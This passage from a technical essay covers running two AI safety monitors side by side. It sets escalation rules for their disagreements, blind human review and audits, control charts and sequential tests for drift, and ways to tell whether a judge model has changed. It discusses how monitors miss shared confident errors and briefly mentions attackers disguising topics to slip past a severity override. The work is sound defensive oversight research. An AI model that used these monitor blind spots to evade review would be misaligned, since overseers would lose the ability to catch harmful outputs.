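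The researchers then ran the cautious version on 570 comparisons from two new sets where Jev was weak. Jev alone was right on 76.1% and GPT-6 on 90.2%. The combination escalated 74% of comparisons, as a good rule should when the first judge is weak. It matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but saved only a quarter of the cost.

Using Jev's confidence to decide which cases go to a human works less well when something causes errors without lowering that confidence. Among Jev's confident verdicts, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was the more elaborately written one, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was. On long answers with no reference text to check against, its confidence averaged 0.91 but did not predict whether its verdicts were right.

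The method also sets a tolerated loss of accuracy without weighting each kind of error by how serious it is. Li and colleagues leave thresholds that include such weights to future work. A safety monitor needs different thresholds for passing a harmful case and flagging a benign one, as in the salmon example.

### Confidence or disagreement as the trigger

A confidence trigger needs one reading of each case, while a disagreement trigger needs at least two, but a judge's stated confidence can be a poor guide. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked a GPT-5.6 model to predict how often each side of a three-sided die would come up. When the description of the die contained no information, the model's average confidence was 90.9 out of 100. When the description said only that the die was weighted, confidence fell to 0.4, although the predictions were about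 equally wrong. With a very informative description, the predictions were almost perfect, but confidence was 14.8. Escalating the dice with the lowest confidence worked no better than choosing dice at random.

Disagreement can be used to measure confidence. Jung and colleagues prompted the judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged the probabilities. On summaries, this lowered GPT-4 Turbo's average gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 20 percentage points to 4. Giving the examples random labels still reduced the gap to 8, so most of the gain came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating real people.

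Disagreement has its own weakness as a trigger, since it can reflect a real division of opinion that another label won't settle. Lail tried to separate divided opinion from the judge's ignorance, using sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled. Sending human labellers the pairs on which the judge seemed most ignorant removed 83% more error than sending those with the greatest total uncertainty. However, choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels did about as well. Lail aimed to learn how people's opinions were distributed, which is a different task from catching harm, but the distinction between divided opinion and ignorance is still useful. If experts have already split evenly on a type of case, one more reviewer adds little, and the team should decide on a rule instead.

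A team with both signals should combine them, as Ba and colleagues do in their risk score. Even combined, they miss errors that every judge makes confidently. Jev gave 2,332 verdicts with a confidence of 1, and about 50 of them were wrong according to the benchmarks' labels. GPT-6 matched Jev in being right or wrong on all but two. Some of those labels are probably mistaken, but any real errors that both models made would have set off neither alarm.

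### Blind review, severe harm and random checks

Seeing a monitor's verdict first can distort a reviewer's own. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which incorrect suggestions from an AI roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. Meta's process guards against this by keeping the first human review blind. Luo and Gao report that in 82.1% of one business agent's conversations, the combined process of judge and human reviewers correctly determined whether the agent had completed its task, compared with 75.6% for the judge alone and 67.9% for the human alone. For a second agent, the figures were 81.7%, 75.0% and 75.0%. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and it's unclear from the results how much of the gain came from blinding.

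The monitors' reasons can still help the final reviewer notice, for example, a coded phrase. A sensible compromise is for the reviewer to record a verdict before seeing the votes and reasons, then decide whether to change it. The team can also count how often those changes improve the verdict.

When the possible harm is severe, a lone flag should always go to a reviewer. If the loss is 10,000 times the cost of a review, the basic rule justifies reading even cases that neither monitor flagged, so it also justifies reading lone flags. Always sending these flags, as a fixed override, avoids relying on a precise estimate of p, which is hardest to obtain for rare and severe harms. It also stops large numbers of more probable but less serious cases from filling the queue.

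The override needs a narrow definition of severe harm. If 1% of the 200,000 cases concern such topics and the monitors behave as usual, the override adds about 190 lone flags to the queue. If the team extends it to topics that cover half the cases, it adds nearly 9,600. The team should define severity by what could happen, not by how alarming a monitor's explanation sounds, and must allow for attackers who disguise the topic.

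The random checks of agreed cases, which are needed to find shared errors, should be blind too. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that the auditors not see the judge's verdict. Such checks can uncover problems that other measures miss. In the first audit that Luo and Gao describe, Meta's judges had been in production for more than a year, and the measures for individual components looked acceptable. But the judges' sensitivity to failures of the agent itself was about two percentage points below their false-alarm rate, so they were detecting these failures no better than chance, and the human reviewers had been making up for it.

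### The complete escalation rule

These parts fit together in the following order:

1. **Estimate the baseline.** For this kind of case, estimate how likely harm is before the votes, and how often working monitors would split.
2. **Weight the vote pattern.** Update the probability of harm according to which monitors flagged the case, using likelihood ratios measured on similar cases.
3. **Apply severity.** Compare the expected costs of leaving the case alone, reviewing it and acting at once, allowing for reviewers' mistakes. Escalate any lone flag if the possible harm is severe.
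4. **Fit capacity.** Set aside places for audits and severe cases, then fill the rest in order of expected saving.
5. **Audit.** Have reviewers check random samples of unflagged cases, dismissed lone flags and automatic actions without seeing the votes, and use the results to correct the earlier estimates.

The three cases below are invented. They use the two monitors from the running example, so a flag from only one monitor multiplies the odds of harm by 1.9, and a flag from both multiplies them by 324. Reviewers catch 90% of harmful cases and wrongly act on 2% of benign ones. All losses are measured in units of one review, and a wrongful action counts as ten.

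| | Harsh product review | Question about a pathogen | Likely phishing email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm before the votes | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Votes | One flag | One flag | Two flags |
| Probability of harm after the votes | 0.9% | 0.2% | 76.6% |
| Loss if harmful | 50 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Expected cost of leaving it alone | 0.5 | 18.9 | 38.3 |
| Expected cost of reviewing it | 1.2 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
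| Expected cost of acting at once | 9.9 | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| Decision | Leave alone | Review | Act at once |

The monitors disagree about both of the first two cases, but the cases need opposite treatment. The pathogen question is less likely to be harmful than the product review, but the possible loss is 200 times greater. Sending the pathogen question to a human reviewer would still have the lowest expected loss if harm on that topic were ten times rarer.

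The phishing email is the most likely to be harmful, and the team should block it without waiting for a reviewer. Review has the higher expected cost because the reviewer in this example would wrongly clear one harmful email in ten. With a perfect reviewer, review would cost only 1, compared with an expected 2.3 for blocking the email immediately. The team should still send a sample of such blocked emails for audit, since flags from both monitors would be much weaker evidence if the monitors shared many false alarms.

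### Does the correction give people a reason to ignore warnings?

A critic could object that people who rely on these calculations will learn to dismiss warnings. Once a team has calculated that 98% of lone flags are harmless, it may stop taking any of them seriously, including the 360 that are not harmless. The worry is reasonable because the people who estimate the probabilities and losses are often the ones who would have to pay for more reviewers, and slightly lowering the estimate of L can eliminate thousands of reviews.

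But a team with limited capacity ignores most warnings anyway, and without the correction it has no good way to choose which ones. Reviewers who can read 50 cases would see about one harmful case if they read disagreements and about 38 if they read double flags. The correction can also raise a warning's priority, as it does for the pathogen question.

To make the expected rate of disagreement harder to misuse, a team should never close a case because of that rate alone. It should also record every flag it leaves unread and publish how much harm it expects to miss. In the running example, a manager who decides not to review lone flags should have to sign off on missing 360 harmful cases per batch.

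The team can then check that number by having reviewers read a random sample of 500 unread lone flags. They should find about nine harmful cases. If they find 25, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, and the team should go back through the flags it left unread.

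## How can a real rise in disagreement be told from ordinary fluctuation?

A control chart can usually distinguish a real rise in disagreement from ordinary fluctuation. It plots the disagreement rate over time, with limits that show how far the rate normally moves by chance. A point outside the limits suggests that something has changed. With two safety monitors, a change in one of them shows up on this chart much sooner than a rise in harm does, so a team also needs charts of the cases that both monitors flag and of those that only one flags.

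### Charting the two monitors

The usual limits lie three standard deviations above and below the average, as Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026) explain in *The I′-chart*. Suppose the monitors in the running example read 1,000 cases a day. They should disagree on 9.6% of them, and the standard deviation of the daily rate is:

√(0.096 × 0.904 / 1,000) = 0.0093, or 0.93 percentage points

The limits are therefore about 6.8% and 12.4%. If nothing changes, chance alone will take the rate outside them about once a year.

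The table shows what different changes would do to the expected daily counts:

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 11 | 48 | 48 | 9.6% |
| Limits | 1–20 | 28–68 | 28–68 | 6.8–12.4% |
| Harm rises from 1% to 3% of cases | 27 | 49 | 49 | 9.8% |
| Harm rises from 1% to 30% | 245 | 60 | 60 | 12.1% |
| B's false-alarm rate doubles to 10% | 13 | 45 | 95 | 14.0% |
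| B's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50% | 7 | 52 | 48 | 9.9% |

Even a thirtyfold rise in harm leaves the expected disagreement rate inside the limits. After such a rise, random variation would push the rate over the upper limit on about two days in five, so the alarm would probably sound within a few days. A tripling of harm would barely change how often the alarm sounds. If B's false-alarm rate doubles, the alarm has a 94% chance of sounding on the first day.

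The chart of joint flags is much more sensitive to harm. If harm tripled, the chart would cross its limit on the first day nearly 90% of the time. If only B's lone flags rise, B has probably become stricter.

These patterns can mislead. If an update made the monitors' false alarms correlate at 0.3, joint flags would rise to about 25 a day, much as they would if harm tripled. But each monitor's lone flags would fall to about 34 a day, which an increase in harm would not cause. Reading a few dozen joint flags would also help distinguish the two causes, because about 90% of them would be harmful if harm had tripled, but only a third if the monitors had started to share false alarms.

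The most dangerous change in the table is the fall in B's sensitivity, and none of the daily charts would reliably show it. Over 30 days, joint flags would drop from about 317 to 209, which is six standard deviations, but a fall in the share of harmful cases to 0.55% would produce the same drop. A would have about 120 more lone flags than B, but that difference is only about two standard deviations from zero. Running B on 100 cases that the team knows are harmful is a quicker test. B should flag about 90 of them, but with this fault it would flag about 50.

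Kappa would be worse to chart than the disagreement rate because it responds strongly to prevalence and only weakly to a change in a monitor. If B's false-alarm rate doubled, kappa would fall only from 0.13 to 0.09, which is less than the standard error of a daily kappa (about 0.05 with 1,000 cases). The same change would move the disagreement rate by almost five standard deviations.

### Limits for busy and quiet periods

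The calculation above assumes that every case has the same fixed chance of producing a disagreement. Anhøj and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails when counts are high. With 200,000 cases a week, the three-standard-deviation limits would be 9.4% and 9.8%. If the underlying rate normally drifts by half a percentage point from week to week, the alarm would sound in about 70% of weeks.

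One remedy is to estimate the variation from the data. The team averages the absolute week-to-week changes in the rate, multiplies the result by 2.66 and sets the limits that far above and below the mean. If the average change is 0.57 percentage points, the limits become 8.1% and 11.1%. Anhøj and colleagues consider such limits less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 data points.

Limits should also widen when there are fewer cases. On a day with 250 cases, the limits for the two monitors' disagreement would be 4.0% and 15.2%. Anhøj and colleagues give an example from a Danish diabetes clinic, where children's average blood sugar seemed abnormally high in April 2020, the first month of Covid lockdown, when few patients came. Once the limits allowed for the small number of patients, the average fell within them.

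### Small changes that last

A three-standard-deviation chart evaluates each day separately, so it is slow to detect a small change. If B's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6%, expected disagreements rise from 96 to 105 a day, and the chart takes about five weeks on average to signal an alarm.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the daily excesses. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a day's count exceeds the expected count. Then:

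today's total = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's total + z − 0.5)

The total keeps returning to zero while the monitors work normally, but a lasting increase makes it climb. The 0.5 is an allowance for ordinary variation. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting it to half the shift that the chart should detect, which here is about one standard deviation. With an alarm at a total of 5, the chart would take about 11 days on average to detect B's new false-alarm rate, and would raise a false alarm about once every two years.

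A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a system for auditing clinical risk models, tested CUSUM charts on models for 16 diseases, with 48 runs at each threshold. At the lowest threshold, the charts detected an artificial shift in 41 runs and gave at least one false alarm in 11. At double that threshold, they detected the shift in 38 runs and gave at least one false alarm in three, but the median detection delay rose from zero to two monitoring periods.

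Checking more often can also create false alarms. A common way to monitor a model judge is to repeat a 5% significance test every time a new result arrives. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), this method gave a false alarm on 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed. Each check has a small chance of error, and a stream of 1,200 items allows many checks.

Sequential tests based on betting avoid this problem. Suppose a team starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that disagreement has risen above 9.6%. Each disagreement multiplies the money by 1.452 and each agreement multiplies it by 0.952. At the normal rate, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the team can't expect to profit. The probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however often the team checks the results. If B's false-alarm rate had doubled just before the betting began, the money would reach 20 units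 after roughly 300 cases.

With this guarantee, a change that follows a long normal period takes much longer to detect, because the bets have lost nearly all the money by then. Practical versions keep starting new bets and control the average time between false alarms instead. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) found that 30 normal cases were enough to set up a test that controlled this average effectively. It also found that, on three datasets, one from a working clinical AI scribe, tests that adapted their bets to the apparent change detected changes faster than fixed tests with the same false-alarm level.

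### False alarms from many charts

A team that runs the four charts in the table above for each of 25 topics has 100 charts. If each chart gives a false alarm on 0.27% of days and the charts are independent, the team will get at least one false alarm on 24% of days, or about every four days. To reduce this to one a year across all 100 charts, the team would have to widen the limits from 3 to about 4.2 standard deviations, and it would then take longer to detect small changes. As a compromise, the team could keep the limits at 3 standard deviations for the few topics where missed harm would be most serious and widen them for the rest.

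Thresholds that ignore the number of cases can produce far more false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with no real change. One popular measure, the population stability index, compares the distribution of new data with that of a reference set, and its usual alarm threshold is 0.2 whatever the sample size. With 50 records a day, the alarm sounded on all 30 days. With 200, it sounded on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more it almost never sounded.

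The detailed results for three other detectors are identical with and without stricter thresholds for multiple tests, so they don't support Singh's conclusion that the stricter thresholds substantially reduced false alarms. Correcting for multiple tests is still sound in theory, but this experiment doesn't show how much it helps.

### When the mix of cases changes

If the mix of cases varies, a daily chart should plot the standardised excess, which already allows for the mix, instead of the raw disagreement rate. A CUSUM chart can make the same adjustment case by case. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* sets out the method for hospitals, where a death after a risky operation is weaker evidence of poor care than a death after a routine one. The same formula works for disagreements. Suppose again that raters normally disagree on 25% of medical conversations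 and 5% of conversations about weapons. If the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of disagreement, a disagreement adds 0.64 to the running total on a weapons conversation but only 0.47 on a medical one. An agreement subtracts 0.05 on a weapons conversation and 0.22 on a medical one.

These weights don't fully remove the effect of the mix. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data and found that false alarms became more frequent as patients' average risk fell. After a large change in the mix, the team should recalculate the alarm threshold as well as the expected counts.

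A change that looks like a new mix may be a technical fault. If a software bug cuts off the last message of each conversation, disagreement may rise even though neither the users nor the monitors have changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish real changes in a population from faults in the data pipeline. They reproduce each kind of change on older, labelled data to estimate how much it harms a model's performance. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two generally improved the estimates. A team could estimate the bug's effect by cutting the last message from labelled conversations and counting the monitors' new errors.

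### Training models to disagree

Disagreement can also show that the incoming cases have become too unfamiliar for a model to handle well. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces a detector based on this idea, called Detectron. It trains new classifiers to match the deployed one on its training data while disagreeing with it as much as possible on a small batch of new, unlabelled cases. The classifiers can disagree more easily when the new cases are unlike the training data, because matching the deployed classifier on that data then constrains their answers less.

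Classifiers can disagree even on familiar data, so Detectron first measures how much they do. It runs the same procedure on 100 fresh batches from the original source, each the same size as the new batch. It raises an alarm if disagreement on the new batch exceeds the 95th percentile of those 100 results. A second version uses the classifiers' combined uncertainty instead of counting disagreements.

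Training new classifiers for each batch is slow and requires the original training data. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that needs neither the extra training nor the original data once the model is deployed. The model's last layer represents a range of plausible classifiers. D3M draws many sets of predictions from that range and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's average prediction. It gets its baseline by repeating this on batches of held-out normal data. In the main tests, the alarm sounded when a new batch's disagreement rate was above the 90th percentile of the baseline rates.

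Both papers used three sets of data on which models are known to do worse: new photographs collected to resemble an older set, tumour slides from other hospitals, and heart disease records from other hospitals. The table gives the share of batches that triggered an alarm, first with 10 cases in a batch and then with 50:

| | Photographs | Tumour slides | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disagreement among separately trained models | 23%, 74% | 10%, 13% | 2%, 32% |
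| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% | 24%, 82% |
| Detectron, uncertainty | 35%, 92% | 97%, 100% | 45%, 100% |
| D3M | 40%, 74% | 89%, 99% | 38%, 69% |

On the tumour slides, ordinary disagreement hardly responded to the change, while Detectron detected it almost every time. Disagreement between the two monitors in the running example is closer to the ordinary kind, because nobody trained them to look for disagreement. A steady disagreement rate is therefore weak evidence that they can still handle the cases coming in.

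The comparison is somewhat biased towards D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues ran it with a 10% false-alarm level, while the figures they give for the older methods match Ginsberg and colleagues' results at 5%. D3M was also erratic on the heart disease records. Its average detection rate fell from 38% with 10 cases to 25% with 20, and with 50 cases the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points.

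Ginsberg and colleagues' main experiments could not show whether an alarm ignores harmless changes, but Nguyen and colleagues tested this for D3M. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. Its accuracy barely fell on records from later years, and D3M rarely gave an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on older patients, accuracy fell clearly, and both D3M and the rival methods gave alarms.

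Both detectors can fail. If Detectron trains its classifiers for too long, they learn to disagree on nearly every case, familiar or not, so their disagreement no longer distinguishes the two. Detectron may also miss a harmful change if the deployed model is too simple a type. It assumes that the right answer for each case stays the same, so it doesn't cover a new policy that changes which requests count as harmful. D3M has a setting that controls how varied its predictions are, and a poor choice can trigger an alarm on every batch.

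A later paper, *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), improved how Detectron trains its classifiers and detected changes more reliably in the heart disease records, which were labelled with five grades of severity. With only two labels, such as harmful and benign, the old and new training methods are mathematically equivalent.

None of these experiments used language models as safety monitors. A team that rents a monitor from another company usually can't retrain it or inspect its last layer, so the team would need to apply these methods to its own classifier. Also, no comparison between models can detect a change that affects all of them in the same way (*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, 2026).

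### Finding out whether the judge changed

A fixed set of cases with human labels can help identify the cause of an alarm. In Li's method, the current judge rescores these cases at regular intervals. A change in the AI system under review can't affect the cases, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge has changed.

Li tested this on streams of 1,200 items, rescoring one of 200 fixed cases for every five items. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge a quarter of the way through. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, and never attributed it to the system under review. That last result is limited evidence, because the new judge was more lenient and the main alarm responded only to falling scores.

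A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made the system look worse. On the first dataset, the method correctly attributed the main alarm to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, provided the team waited for up to 300 more items after the alarm before deciding. The method can be badly wrong when there are too few fixed cases. With 50 cases and one new score for every 20 items, it attributed the alarm to the system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

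The method tracks average scores, so it can miss changes that cancel out. After the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash, average scores for correctness fell by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two judges gave the same score on just 70% of items. Some of that disagreement is probably ordinary inconsistency. For a monitor that classifies cases as harmful or benign, a team should chart sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately on the fixed cases.

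### When to set a new baseline

A team needs a new baseline after any deliberate change to a rater, such as a new model, prompt or threshold. It also needs one after a lasting change in the cases or a new policy, even if the monitors stay the same. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge can lose its agreement with people simply because users or policies have changed.

Resetting a chart's baseline automatically is dangerous because the chart can then treat a fault as normal. *Developing a system that can automatically detect health changes using transfer times* describes a system that tracks how quickly older people move between rooms. After three alarm days in a row, it can recalculate its average and standard deviation from the previous 14 days so that it can detect further changes. Suppose the two monitors' chart did this after B's false-alarm rate doubled. The 14 days would include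 11 normal days and three faulty ones, which would raise the average to 10.5% and the upper limit to about 17%, so the chart would treat the faulty rate of 14% as normal.

Tolerances that adjust to human disagreement carry a similar risk. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly check in which people rate about 300 texts. The LLM judge passes if its score is no more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. When people disagree more, the tolerance widens, which is fair if the texts are harder that week. But if the raters have become careless or the guidelines have become unclear, the check will also pass a judge that has become worse.

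A safer procedure is for the team to run the old and new versions of the monitor on the same recent cases before making the change, so that a different mix of cases can't explain any difference between them. The team also runs both on the fixed labelled set, which should contain plenty of harmful cases, and adopts the new version only if its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are acceptable. It starts collecting data for a new baseline only after adopting the new version.

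The baseline also needs enough data. With five days of 1,000 cases each, the estimated disagreement rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the estimate were 9.2% instead of 9.6%, false alarms at the upper limit would be more than three times as common. They would stay that common until the next reset, because every later day uses the same limits. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) recommends resampling the baseline data to choose limits that will very probably keep the false alarm rate below a chosen level.

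If the alarm sounds and nobody has deliberately changed anything, the team should keep the old baseline until it finds the cause. People may start to ignore an alarm that sounds every day, so the team can add a second chart with the new level as its baseline to catch any further change. The original alarm should stay open until someone has checked the monitors on the labelled cases and explained the rise.
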